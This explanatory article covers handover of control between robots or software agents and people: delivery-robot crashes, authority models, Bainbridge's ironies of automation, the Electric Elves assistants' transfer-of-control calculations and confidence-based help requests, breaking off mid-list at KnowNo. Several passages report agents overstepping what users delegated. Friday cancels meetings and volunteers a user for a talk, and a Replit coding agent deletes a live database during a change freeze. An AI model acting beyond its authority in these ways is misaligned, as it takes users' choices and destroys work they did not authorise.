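# Handover of control between people and robots: why the timing is hard and how it leads to ethical failures

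## What a handover of control is and how it can go wrong

A handover of control is the passing of authority over a task from a robot to a person, or from a person to a robot. "Robot" here means any machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them, including cars and aircraft systems. A handover is needed when a machine can do most of a job but not all of it, for example, when an automated car reaches the end of the motorway, an autopilot disconnects, or a delivery robot comes to a road it cannot assess. Psychologists and engineers have worked on the problem since at least the early 1980s, first in process plants and cockpits. Much of the difficulty lies in the timing.

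Delivery robots are the simplest example. Starship Technologies runs small wheeled robots that carry food and groceries along pavements, and Starship's *Leading the world in autonomous delivery* reports that they make 125,000 road crossings a day. The robots cross only at points the company has already mapped. According to Starship's *Robots and road users* (2022), their sensors detect moving objects up to 90 metres away, and a robot that detects a car or pedestrian nearby keeps waiting, or backs up if it has already started crossing. Starship's *What can we help you with?* states the policy: "If in doubt, the robot will not cross." When a robot is stuck, a person can help. A speaker in a video by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) describes a sidewalk robot that meets a fallen tree, stops and alerts remote operators, who help it find a way round.

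Suppose a robot at a kerb cannot tell whether an approaching van will stop. The handover trigger is the rule or measured quantity that makes the robot call for a person, such as an estimated chance of safe crossing below 99 percent. Takeover is the moment the person starts to control the robot, which may be well after the request. An override happens when one side imposes its action without the other's agreement, as when the operator halts a robot that is already rolling or the robot brakes against the operator's joystick. The side that prevails in such a disagreement has final authority. The wait cost is the harm or loss that grows while the robot stands at the kerb without a decision.

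That harm can fall on someone who has no part in the handover. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue while a Starship robot sat motionless on the curb cut, the ramp she needed. She writes, in an account carried by the National Center on Disability and Journalism, that she was still in the street when the light turned green and had to squeeze past the robot onto the sidewalk. In a post reproduced by the trade outlet Food On Demand, she attributed the danger to a robot that "hasn't sensed a safe time to cross". The university paused testing of the robots less than two hours after she posted, according to *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* in The Pitt News.

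Two related ideas are easy to confuse with a handover of control. Roboticists also use "handover" for passing an object, such as a screwdriver from gripper to hand, which is a problem of reach and grip. In shared control, the person and the robot steer at the same time and software blends their commands. If *a* is the person's share of control, the combined command is *a* × (person's command) + (1 − *a*) × (robot's command). A handover is the special case in which *a* jumps between 0 and 1. The thesis *Shared control and authority distribution for robotic teleoperation* develops blended systems for remote robots, using haptics (forces that the operator feels).

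In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice but does not steer it. Starship's *7 million deliveries and counting* describes robots with human assistants on standby and "nobody controlling them remotely". Advice can still amount to control, though. If a robot crosses whenever the adviser answers "clear", the adviser is deciding when it crosses, even though the robot still steers itself.

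### Who holds authority, and who can start a handover

Catherine Tessier, of the French aerospace laboratory Onera, and Frédéric Dehais, of the aeronautics school ISAE, think designers should talk less about a robot's autonomy and more about authority. Autonomy describes only the machine. In *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (2012), they argue that designs that start from autonomy often treat the operator as "an infallible resort", someone who is always there and always right.

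By their definition, X has authority over a resource with respect to Y if X can control it to Y's detriment. Authority comes in three strengths. Access lets X use the resource. Pre-emptability lets X take it while Y is using it. A control guarantee means Y cannot take it back from X, which amounts to final authority. If both sides have only access, each has to wait for the other to let go. If both have pre-emptability, they can keep taking control from each other indefinitely.

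The person, the machine or both may have the right to start a change of control. In adjustable autonomy, only the person can start one. The person may foresee trouble that the machine misses, but may also react slowly or wrongly. In adaptive autonomy, only the machine can start a change, which is faster but leaves the person unable to step in when the machine seems to be misbehaving. In mixed initiative, both can. Tessier and Dehais favour this approach if designers tune it well, though they criticise one such scheme because it detects disagreements but doesn't settle who should prevail.

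For cars, the levels of driving automation set by the standards body SAE International largely determine who has to be ready:

- At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, and the driver watches the road throughout.
- At Level 3 the system drives under set conditions and the driver may look away, but must take over after a transition demand, the car's formal request.
- At Level 4 the system drives within a limited domain and needs no person to rescue it.

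If the driver does not take over, the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a stop. Level 3 is the difficult level of automation because it lets drivers stop paying attention but still relies on them to take over.

### The errors

A handover can go wrong in at least these ways:

- It comes too late. The request reaches the operator when the van is two seconds away and no answer could help.
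- It comes needlessly. The robot calls at every empty crossing, and the operator learns to approve without looking.
- Control goes to someone unready, who could do the task but has been watching a different robot.
- Control goes to someone less able, who is attentive but sees or reacts worse than the machine.
- It never comes, and the robot carries on out of its depth.
- One side refuses to yield when the other should have control.

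Two crashes in Chicago in March 2026 show why adding a person does not by itself prevent accidents. On March 22, a Serve Robotics delivery robot went through the glass of a bus shelter. The company's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) that three sensors had failed at once. Two days later, a Coco Robotics robot hit another shelter after a remote operator chose to steer it around a post and through the shelter. Dull light had made the glass hard to detect through the robot's sensors.

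A person may refuse to yield control because they don't understand what the robot is doing, not because they are stubborn. Tessier and Dehais report an experiment in which 13 people each worked with a ground robot searching for targets. When the robot found one, the operator took manual control to identify it. The experimenters then triggered a battery failure, which made the robot head back to base on its own. A battery icon changed colour, the mode display blinked, and the words "Back to base" appeared. Nine of the 13 did not understand what was happening and kept trying to identify the target while the robot tried to leave. Eye-tracking showed that they had not looked at the relevant parts of the screen.

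In a follow-up with 11 people, the interface replaced the video image they were staring at with a message about the battery for four seconds. Nine gave control back immediately. The other two said they had understood but thought there was time to finish. These samples are small, but the better alarm got those two people's attention without resolving the disagreement about how long the battery would last.

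### A rule in expected costs

The simplest rule for the decision is to hand over when the expected cost of the robot continuing exceeds the expected cost of the person acting plus the cost of the switch. Let *r* be the robot's chance of a harmful error, *h* the person's chance, *C* the cost of such an error and *S* the cost of switching, which includes the interruption and the delay. The robot should hand over when

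*rC* > *hC* + *S*, or equivalently *r* − *h* > *S*/*C*.

So whether the robot should hand over control depends on how much better the person would do, not only on the robot's own doubt. In an invented example, an error is a loss of 10,000 units and a switch is a loss of 5. The robot errs once in 1,000 crossings and the operator once in 5,000. The average loss is 10 units if the robot continues and 7 if it hands over, so it should hand over. If the operator has only three seconds to look and therefore errs once in 1,500 crossings, the average loss from handing over rises to nearly 12 units. The robot should then keep control, even though it has become no more competent. A robot can use the same comparison to decide when to take control from a person.

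Stopping is another option, but it can also cause problems. "If in doubt, the robot will not cross" is a sensible policy if waiting does no harm, but on Forbes Avenue it did. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that halting can itself be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or bearing a load. The formula also adds up losses without regard to who bears them, which matters ethically.

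To use the rule, the robot needs estimates of three quantities, and it is badly placed to make any of them.

A robot can also misjudge its own chance of error. Its confidence should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the robot is right. Of all the crossings it rates 99 percent safe, about 99 in 100 should be safe. Calibration tends to be worse in unfamiliar situations, because the robot has few past cases to check its confidence against. Serve relied on several sensors so that when one failed, the others would catch the mistake. If three sensors each independently missed an obstacle once in 100 times, all three would miss it once in a million. But a pane of clean glass in flat light can make all three fail together, so a robot that multiplied their separate failure rates would be far too confident. In the example above, a robot that wrongly put its own error rate at one in 2,000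 would keep control when it should have handed it over, even though it followed the rule.

The person's chance of error gets much less attention from engineers. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research, and only nine concerned monitoring the human's performance. All five experts they interviewed thought such monitoring was essential but hard, because a person's understanding and intentions are much harder to measure than physical performance. Tessier and Dehais tried to infer tunnelled attention from eye movements and heart rate, with encouraging early results. That method could work for an operator at a desk, but not for a passer-by.

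The time left depends on things outside the robot's control, such as whether the van brakes. It has to be compared with the time a person needs to respond, which designers have modelled with formulas and measured in drivers. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a handover communicate the current state, the hazard, the active task, the system's limits, the available actions and the remaining response time. This is good advice, but reading all of that takes up some of the remaining time.

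Designers can avoid the estimates by setting triggers in advance, such as a battery level or the detection of a target. Tessier and Dehais acknowledge that these triggers are objective, but find them so specific to one mission that they rarely work for another.

### Why automation leaves people the hardest moments

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument that the person's chance of error will be high exactly when it matters. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial process control. She observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they "cannot think how to automate". One of these tasks is taking over when the automatic system fails. Something is then probably wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter load than usual.

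Under automation, operators lose that skill for lack of practice. Their manual control deteriorates, and so does their ability to recall how the plant behaves, so an operator who was once experienced may now be an inexperienced one. An operator who must act at once also has no time to get a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this.

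Having a person watch the machine continuously does not solve the problem. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. And if the computer makes the decisions because it is faster and considers more factors than a person can, the person cannot check them in real time, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

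In the rule, *h* can change for the same person. Automation tends to raise it, and a better robot can make each remaining handover worse. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) describes a fleet in Seoul that covers 99.2 percent of its distance without human intervention and more than 7,000 kilometres a month autonomously. The other 0.8 percent is about 56 kilometres a month, and it probably includes more than its share of the difficult places.

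The argument applies more to some jobs than to others. A remote operator who takes calls from a large fleet gets plenty of practice, so skill should decay less than in Bainbridge's plants, but each call may come from a street the operator was not watching. A driver whose car handles the motorway for months gets little practice there and may not be watching the road when the car hands back control. Bainbridge recommended shutting down automatically where that is simple and cheap, rehearsing emergency responses on simulators, and automating the response to failures that unfold within seconds. If nobody can make that automatic response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, the process should not be built.

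### When a failure is an ethical one

Mavridou and colleagues found no case studies that included ethical requirements, and the engineering literature offers no ready definition of an ethical failure in a handover. The working definition here is a failure that wrongs someone, in one of four ways:

- by avoidable harm, including serious danger, as when a robot waiting on a ramp leaves a wheelchair user in traffic;
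- by taking a choice that was theirs, as when a powered wheelchair refuses a slope that its user knows and wants to climb;
- by giving them a duty they could not fulfil, as when a car returns control to a driver one second before impact;
- by blaming them for what they could not control, as when a company disciplines an operator for hitting something the camera never showed.

Any of these can happen without a technical fault, and a technical fault does not always lead to one. *Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies* (Tolmeijer, Weiss et al., 2020) separates system failures, in which a robot does not do what its makers built it to do, from design failures, in which it works as intended but the intended behaviour is wrong. The Pittsburgh robot fits the design category because it was built to wait for a safe gap, and waiting put someone in danger. Serve's crash was a system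 failure that broke some glass and hurt nobody. Serve then slowed its robots near bus shelters. If it had known of the problem and changed nothing, a second crash would be hard to excuse as a mere technical fault.

Blame is harder to assign when authority moves back and forth. Florian Gros, Tessier and Thierry Pichevin discuss this problem for armed robots in a paper in *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Rights and Duties of Autonomous Agents*, edited by Boissier, Bonnet and Tessier (2012). They would let a robot take authority from an operator who is exhausted or stressed, or who has missed an alarm. While the operator has authority, the operator is responsible for accidents, as the user of a tool would be. For when the robot has authority, they propose a contract between the two. Each monitors the other, whoever breaks the terms loses authority, and whoever detects a coming accident and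 does nothing is as responsible as the one who causes it. An operator at fault would face legal consequences, and a robot at fault would have parts replaced or be reprogrammed.

The proposal is tentative, but it has the advantage of settling who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Its weakness is the duty to monitor. If Bainbridge is right, a person cannot reliably check a fast machine in real time, so under a contract that requires this, operators would be blamed for the result of failing in a duty they could not fulfil.

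The Coco crash falls somewhere in between. The company attributed it to "a combination of environmental conditions and operator judgment", and told its operators never to drive through a bus shelter, however clear the way looks. The operator chose that route, so the company could fairly tell them not to choose it again. It is less fair to blame them for failing to see glass that the robot's own sensors could barely detect.

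## Electric Elves: a system that calculated when to hand decisions to its user

The expected-cost rule treats delay as a fixed part of the cost of switching. In an office, the user may answer in a minute, in an hour or not at all, and other people may be waiting for the answer. Electric Elves, a team of software assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, had this problem in 2000. After a version without an equation failed, its designers expressed the handover decision as one.

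Each user had an assistant called Friday, named after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe's *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002) describes how ten members of a research group used these assistants around the clock for seven months. The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings in that time. If a user was running late, Friday could postpone the meeting and notify the other attendees through their own Fridays. It could also volunteer its user to give a talk, post the user's whereabouts on a web page and order lunch. Friday reached people through a dialog box on their workstation, a mobile phone or a Palm VII handheld computer, which could carry a GPS receiver.

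The hardest and most frequent decision was judging whether the user would get to a meeting on time. Friday had good reason to ask, because the user usually knew and Friday usually had to guess. But each question interrupted the user, and if the meeting was at three and the user hadn't replied by five past, a room full of people was wasting time waiting.

### Two decision trees and a time-out

The first version of Friday learned from its user. It recorded roughly a dozen facts about each situation, then asked what the user wanted done and whether Friday should take such decisions alone in future. A standard program called C4.5 used the answers to build two decision trees, each a branching series of questions about a case, such as where the user is, that ends in a choice. One tree determined the action, and the other determined whether Friday or the user should decide.

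Neither tree took account of how long an answer might take. When the verdict was to ask the user, Friday asked and then waited indefinitely, while the other attendees sat in the meeting room without any word. The designers therefore added a time limit. If five minutes passed without an answer, Friday acted on its own. This helped, but once the system was running day and night, Scerri and colleagues recorded four bad failures:

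- Milind Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with his division director.
- David Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- One Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk he did not want to give.

The time-out directly caused the mistakes over Pynadath's cancelled meeting and Tambe's talk. In the case of the director, Friday had generalised too far from a few examples, and the Friday that kept postponing was applying its learned rule correctly. Still, it was odd that the time-out gave decisions back to Friday after five minutes, since the second tree had passed them to users who did not trust Friday to make them.

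Five minutes was also a poor estimate of how long people take to respond. Scerri and colleagues later estimated the average response time at five minutes for users at a workstation, an hour for users reached by Palm handheld, and two days for users deciding whether to give a talk. If answers arrive at random with those averages, 63 percent of workstation replies would come within five minutes, compared with 8 percent of Palm replies and about 0.2 percent of replies about talks, so users would have almost no say in decisions about talks.

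Tambe's talk is the clearest ethical failure of the four. Whether to speak was his choice, and Friday made it for him in front of his colleagues, so he had to either give the talk or back out. The cancelled meeting with the director also took a choice from him, and may have made it look as if he had cancelled. The 50 postponements wronged the other attendees, who had no part in the arrangement between that Friday and its user. No single delay did much harm, but they suffered the consequences, as the wheelchair user on Forbes Avenue did with far more at stake. Pynadath's cancelled meeting seems closest to an ordinary office blunder, though it affected the whole group.

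Complaints like Tambe's are now common. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695 failures, 261 of which involved an agent that went beyond what its user thought they had delegated.

### Horvitz's one-shot rule

There was already a rule for deciding when software should act and when it should ask. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set it out in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), using a program called LookOut that read emails as the user opened them and offered to create calendar appointments. From the text of a message, LookOut estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted an appointment. Acting has the higher expected utility, meaning the average value over the possible outcomes, when

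*p* × (gain from a wanted action) > (1 − *p*) × (loss from an unwanted one).

The program should therefore act when *p* exceeds loss / (loss + gain). If the loss from an unwanted appointment window is three times the gain from a wanted one, the threshold is 0.75.

LookOut's third option was to ask the user. A question annoys people less than an unwanted action does, but helps them less than a wanted one. This usually produced two thresholds for *p*. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between them and acted above the higher one. It came with default utilities, and users could replace these or set the two thresholds themselves.

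The rule picks an option once and does not cover what to do if the user doesn't answer a question. Scerri and colleagues criticise it for this, which is slightly unfair, because LookOut did have a time-out, whose length varied with the probability that the user wanted help. When the time ran out, though, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That was acceptable because the user could still create the appointment by hand, whereas if Friday had disappeared, the people in the meeting room would still have been waiting.

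*Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, by Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel and also from 1999, takes delay into account. It proposes interrupting people about an email when they can expect to lose more by reading it later than by being interrupted. Suppose a message loses 2 units of value a minute and its recipient would otherwise read it in 20 minutes. An immediate alert is then worthwhile if the loss from the interruption is less than 40 units. This calculation determines when to interrupt the recipient, but not who should decide if the recipient ignores the alert.

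### Strategies instead of single handovers

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers and delays that ends when somebody decides. "Ask, wait five minutes, then decide alone" is one such strategy. "Ask, postpone the meeting, ask again, then decide alone" is another. Deciding at once and asking and waiting forever are the two shortest. To compare strategies, the model needs four things:

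- Decision quality is the expected worth of a decision by the user (*U*) or by the agent (*A*), allowing for the chance of a mistake and what the mistake would cost.
- Response probability describes when an answer is likely to come. Write *f*(*t*) for the probability density of an answer at time *t*, and *N*(*T*) for the chance that none has come by time *T*.
- Wait cost is now a function of time, *W*(*t*), the total built up by time *t*.
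- An action that buys time, such as postponing a meeting by 15 minutes, has a price of its own and slows the wait cost. Just after the postponement, another minute of silence costs only as much as it would have 15 minutes before the original start.

For "ask, wait *T* minutes, then decide alone", the expected utility is

*V*(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *f*(*t*) [*U* − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *N*(*T*) [*A* − *W*(*T*)].

The integral covers every moment at which the user might answer before time *T*, and counts the quality of the user's decision minus a penalty for the wait so far. The last term covers the case in which the user hasn't answered by *T* and the agent decides, with the penalty for the full wait subtracted. A strategy that includes a postponement needs another term for each stage, but the principle is the same.

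### Working out how long to wait

Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 4. The user's answers arrive at random at a rate of 0.2 a minute, so they take five minutes on average. The penalty for waiting t minutes is 0.1*t², so each minute of waiting is worse than the one before.

After *T* minutes of silence, should the agent wait a moment longer? The wait cost is now rising at 0.2*T* a minute. The chance of an answer is 0.2 a minute, and an answer would gain 10 − 4 = 6. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the expected gain is larger than the extra cost, so the agent should stop when

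0.2*T* = 0.2 × 6, which gives *T* = 6 minutes.

Differentiating *V*(*T*) gives the same answer. The derivative is *N*(*T*) [0.2 (*U* − *A*) − *W*′(*T*)], which is positive before six minutes and negative afterwards. The agent should therefore stop waiting when the marginal wait cost, *W*′(*T*), equals the response rate, 0.2, times the gap in quality, *U* − *A*.

If the agent decides alone immediately, the result is worth 4. If it waits indefinitely, it always gets the user's decision, which is worth 10, but the delay subtracts an average of 5, leaving 5. If it waits up to six minutes for the user before deciding alone, the expected value is about 6.5, and it decides alone 30 percent of the time.

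Now suppose the agent's likely mistake is cancelling a meeting with the director, so its decision is worth −20. The gap in quality becomes 30, the condition becomes 0.2*T* = 0.2 × 30, and the agent should wait 30 minutes.

| Strategy | Value if the agent's decision is worth 4 | Value if it is worth −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 4 | −20 |
| Wait 5 minutes, then decide | 6.5 | −2.4 |
| Wait 6 minutes, then decide | 6.5 | −0.7 |
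| Wait 30 minutes, then decide | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Wait forever | 5 | 5 |

The designers' five-minute limit is almost perfect in the first case and terrible in the second. If the two cases are equally common, the best single time-out is 18 minutes, but its average value is 5.1, hardly better than never timing out. Setting the time-out separately for each case gives an average of 5.8.

The result depends on each minute of waiting doing more harm than the last. If every minute did the same harm, the comparison would come out the same way at every moment, and the agent should either decide at once or wait forever. Scerri and colleagues prove that when the rate of harm does not increase and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that was right to hand over control should never take it back, even if the total harm could become large.

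The time-out also depends on where the user is. If the user has only a Palm and answers after an hour on average, the same condition gives a time-out of two and a half minutes when the agent's decision is worth −20. The agent will then almost certainly make a bad decision alone, because waiting longer would be worse. Postponing the meeting could help, but only if the user is likely to reply in the extra time. In the version of the model that Scerri and colleagues plotted, a postponement gains most when the chance of a reply is middling, because a prompt user would have answered anyway and an unreachable one probably won't answer in the next 15 minutes either.

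### What happened when Friday did the calculation

Real meetings involve more than one question and one deadline, because users move about and meetings get postponed. The designers therefore built the model into a Markov decision process, a standard way of planning under uncertainty. It lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a numerical reward for each outcome. An algorithm uses these to work out a policy, the action with the highest expected total reward for each state.

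For a single meeting, Friday had about 2,800 states, each combining factors such as the user's location, the time left and any response from the user. It could ask the user, wait, postpone or cancel the meeting, or announce whether the user was coming. Rewards rose if the meeting took place and the user attended, and fell with rescheduling, colleagues' waiting time and the trouble of contacting the user. One resulting policy was to ask the user, wait if no answer came, and then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if the user was still elsewhere.

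None of the four failures happened again. The large penalty for a wrong cancellation made Friday ask before cancelling, and one long postponement now scored better than many short ones. The designers had also given a fourth postponement an infinite penalty, and that limit alone would have prevented another run of 50. For most users, about half of all meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes on its own. According to the designers, its remaining mistakes were mostly asking a few minutes too early.

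This evidence from real use is encouraging, but it's hard to know how much weight to give it. Tambe, Pynadath and Scerri both designed and used the system, there was no comparison group, and they admit that they could not establish whether Friday's decisions were the best available. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Others felt that the tracking reduced their privacy. *Electric Elves* (2008), a retrospective by Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, lists privacy and office social norms among the project's main lessons, alongside the handover problem.

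One part of the system did not need the full decision process. Friday agents bid in auctions to decide who would give a research talk, and another agent had to decide when to stop waiting for bids. Because the meetings and bidding patterns varied little, the model predicted that one fixed strategy would be enough. Scerri and colleagues replaced the decision process with three lines of code that waited for the team leader, then decided alone. When run on the logs of three auctions, the short program closed them at nearly the same time as the full one. A fixed rule is enough when the situation hardly varies, but ordinary meetings varied more.

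They then varied the costs. As the cost of rescheduling a meeting increased, the number of states in which Friday asked the user rose and then fell. When the cost was low, Friday could reschedule alone because a mistake hardly mattered. When it was very high, Friday could confidently rule out rescheduling, and more often just told the team that the user wasn't coming. It asked most at costs in between, where the right choice was unclear. Raising the cost of colleagues' waiting time produced the same rise and fall, but at the high end Friday asked less because it could not risk a slow reply, even though it was still unsure.

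So a designer who wants Friday to consult its user more can't just raise the penalty for mistakes or delays, because beyond some point that makes it consult less. Friday also consulted its user less often as the expected response time grew, and stopped altogether if the user was slow enough. This is efficient, but people who are hard to reach lose their say over their own commitments. The formula penalizes a bad decision about Tambe's talk, but has no separate penalty for making a good decision that was his to make.

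### Constraints that no reward can outweigh

Users soon asked for more control over when Friday could act alone, so the designers gave them a tool for setting safety constraints that forbade or required particular states or actions. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to noon, because that was lunchtime. Others required Friday to ask them in certain situations, such as when a meeting was due to start and they were in their office, where they knew they would answer.

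The planning algorithm applies these constraints before it compares expected utilities, rather than treating them as large penalties. It first discards any action that could break a prohibition, then tries to satisfy as many requirements as possible. If every action in some state is forbidden, the state itself becomes forbidden, and so does any earlier action that might lead there. Scerri and colleagues prove that, when the algorithm marks a starting state as safe, the agent will break a prohibition with probability zero. This guarantee doesn't cover real events that have zero probability in the model.

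*Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for newer assistants, also says that a large enough benefit should not offset a lack of authorisation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes what can happen when authorisation is not a strict requirement. A coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during an explicit freeze on changes. The user had repeatedly told it not to change anything, but such instructions do not remove the action from the agent's options.

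In practice users set few constraints. They had ten distinct constraints between them, which eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states but left Friday with an average of about 2.5 permitted actions in each remaining state. No single user was able or willing to supply ten. Friday therefore still had to calculate which action to take in most cases.

A constraint can also move the harm to someone else. If a user forbids Friday to act alone just before a meeting and then doesn't answer, colleagues are left waiting in a room, which was the original problem. The constraint protects the user's choice, but the colleagues could set constraints only on their own Fridays.

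### The numbers the calculation needs

Like the simpler rule, the calculation depends on estimates that designers rarely have. It uses values for decision quality, response time and the harm caused by waiting, and the Electric Elves team had to assume or estimate most of them.

Friday's decision process assumed that a user who answered was right. If the user said to postpone by 15 minutes, Friday planned on the user arriving 15 minutes late. This is close to the "infallible resort" that Tessier and Dehais warn against, but milder, because people tend to know where they are going to be. The same assumption would be a poor one for a tired operator looking at an unfamiliar street. Judging whether the person's decision should prevail at all requires a model in which the person can be mistaken.

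The response rate can be measured, but it changes when the user leaves the workstation. Suppose that the agent in the worked example believes its user is at a workstation and waits six minutes for a reply, but the user has left with a Palm and takes an hour on average to respond. The value of the strategy drops from 6.5 to 1.2, which is less than the 4 the agent would have got by making the decision itself without asking. The calculation also assumes that the chance of a reply in the next minute is the same however long the user has been silent. A user who has ignored a question for 20 minutes is probably away, so the agent should lower its estimate of the response rate as the silence continues. Asking several questions at once also makes a prompt answer to any of them less likely, but Scerri and colleagues left this problem for later work.

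Wait cost is the most awkward of the three because it requires a judgment as well as measurement. Someone has to decide how many minutes of ten colleagues' time are worth one unwanted talk. The designers set such weights by hand and then tested how changing them affected the policy. Near the chosen values the policy barely changed. Elsewhere it could change sharply, especially when they varied how much a meeting was worth without the user, and they warn that other applications might fall in those unstable regions.

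The same choices arise in today's software assistants, which have many more tools. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) distinguishes agents that act immediately, after a fixed delay, after a calculated delay, or only once someone has acknowledged the action. Friday's first version waited for acknowledgement, its second used a fixed delay, and its third calculated the delay. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues recommend transfer-of-control strategies for current assistants. Their example is a calendar assistant that may move a routine appointment but should not cancel an important meeting on its own. They add that the models must account for whether an action can be reversed and whether the person is available.

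Scerri and colleagues suggest as future work that an agent could make a reversible decision and let the user undo it, so that nobody has to wait. This would have helped in 2000. Friday could have provisionally put Tambe down for the talk and given him two days to decline, although his silence would still have counted as consent. Another approach that needs fewer numbers is to have a robot ask for help when its confidence is low, but confidence alone doesn't account for how long the answer will take or who is waiting for it.

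## Experiments with robots that ask for help

A robot that asks for help when its confidence is low needs a numerical estimate of that confidence. If the robot learned its behaviour by trial and error, the estimate usually has to come from the same learning that produced its mistakes.

### Four ways to measure confidence

Suppose a robot dog has to find a tennis ball in a maze. In Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, the robot keeps a table with one value for each action in each situation. The value estimates the total reward the robot will collect if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After every move, the program adjusts that action's value slightly to reflect the result. Once training ends, the robot takes the action with the highest value.

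Some of those values will be wrong because training ended too soon or rarely reached that part of the maze, and the table doesn't show which ones are unreliable. An action that happened to work on its only two trials can have a much higher value than the alternatives, so the robot's policy can look most certain where the robot has the least experience.

At the University of Colorado Boulder, Crockett, Ruvane and colleagues compared four confidence measures as handover triggers (*Effective Human-in-the-loop Control Handover via Confidence-Aware Autonomy*). Each simulated maze had 60 squares, and the robot could face in eight directions, giving 480 states. The robot could turn left, turn right or move forward. It gained 100 points for reaching the ball, lost 100 for entering a trap and lost one for any other move. The team trained a robot in each of 200 mazes and stopped training early so that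 the robots would still make mistakes. They counted an action as right if the robot, carrying on alone, would reach the ball within 30 moves. On average, 91.8 percent of actions were right.

The four measures were:

- Count of examples: how many training runs had visited the state.
- Choice difficulty: the gap between the values of the best action and the second best.
- Gaussian choice difficulty: the same gap, but using a high estimate of each value that allows for how much it varied in training.
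- Historical upper confidence bound: the gap between an action's current value and the upper end of its 20 most recent values. A small gap means that the value has settled, which counts as high confidence.

Each robot asked for help in the 15 percent of states where its confidence was lowest. The historical bound did best, flagging 82.7 percent of wrong actions and leaving 90.9 percent of right ones alone. Choice difficulty came second, flagging 67.3 percent of wrong actions. It did badly where two routes were equally good, because the gap between them was small even though either would have worked. The Gaussian version flagged only 28.9 percent. Counting examples was the worst measure overall, because the robots passed through the squares near their starting point so often that those states always counted as familiar, even if the robot had not learned the right action there.

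The historical bound also misses some errors, because it detects only values that are still changing. A value that has stopped changing will look reliable even if it is wrong.

### What the percentages mean in 1,000 decisions

At 91.8 percent accuracy, 1,000 decisions include 918 right ones and 82 wrong ones. The best measure divides them like this:

| | Robot asks | Robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|
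| Action would have been right | 84 | 834 |
| Action would have been wrong | 68 | 14 |

If the person always answers correctly, errors fall from 82 to 14, but the person gets about 152 requests for help, more than half of them unnecessary. This is a nuisance with one robot, but a fleet of vehicles that asked this often would need a lot of staff.

Most of the needless requests come from the 15 percent setting. With 150 requests and only 82 errors to find, the robot would make 68 needless requests even with a perfect measure. A fixed percentage also doesn't account for how bad errors and interruptions are. In the flagged states, the robot is wrong about 45 percent of the time. If the person is wrong 5 percent of the time, then under the expected-cost rule the robot should ask only when an interruption is less than 40 percent as bad as an error. That is probably true when the error is walking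 into a trap, but not when it is taking a slightly longer route.

Crockett and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 94.4 percent for the best measure. A robot that never asked for help would score higher, at about 95.7 percent, because confidence in right actions raises the score and most actions are right. The share of errors flagged is much more informative.

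The table counts every state in the maze equally, but on actual journeys the robots spent most of their time in states where they were confident, and they asked for help on only 3.2 percent of moves. The balance between useful and needless requests on those moves could be quite different from the balance in the table.

### Seven people and a card game

The team then tested the best measure on people. Seven participants supervised the robot for two rounds of two minutes each while playing a card-matching game on another screen. In one round they had to notice for themselves that the robot was in trouble and press the space bar to take over. In the other, the robot beeped whenever its confidence was low and waited for a command.

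The robot found 24.0 balls on average when it asked for help and 19.3 when it didn't. Participants also matched slightly more cards when the robot asked (19.1 versus 16.9), but the difference was not statistically significant. All seven participants said the round without alarms took more mental effort.

Seven people is a very small sample, and the statistics are hard to check. The paper calls the study between-subjects, although everyone did both rounds, and the degrees of freedom it reports fit neither design. A bigger problem is that only one round had an alarm. A crude alarm that sounded whenever the robot got stuck might have worked just as well. The result is decent evidence that busy supervisors benefit from being called, as Bainbridge's argument about vigilance would suggest, but weak evidence for this way of measuring confidence.

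### KnowNo: choosing the threshold from a target

The 15 percent threshold was arbitrary. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, instead calculates a threshold from the success rate the user wants. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it in KnowNo, a system for robots that get their plans from a large language model. The language models it used are now several generations old, but the method works with any model that can score its options.

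Their main example is a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo handles this as follows:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The program then asks the model which option is correct. The probability that the model gives to each letter is that option's score.
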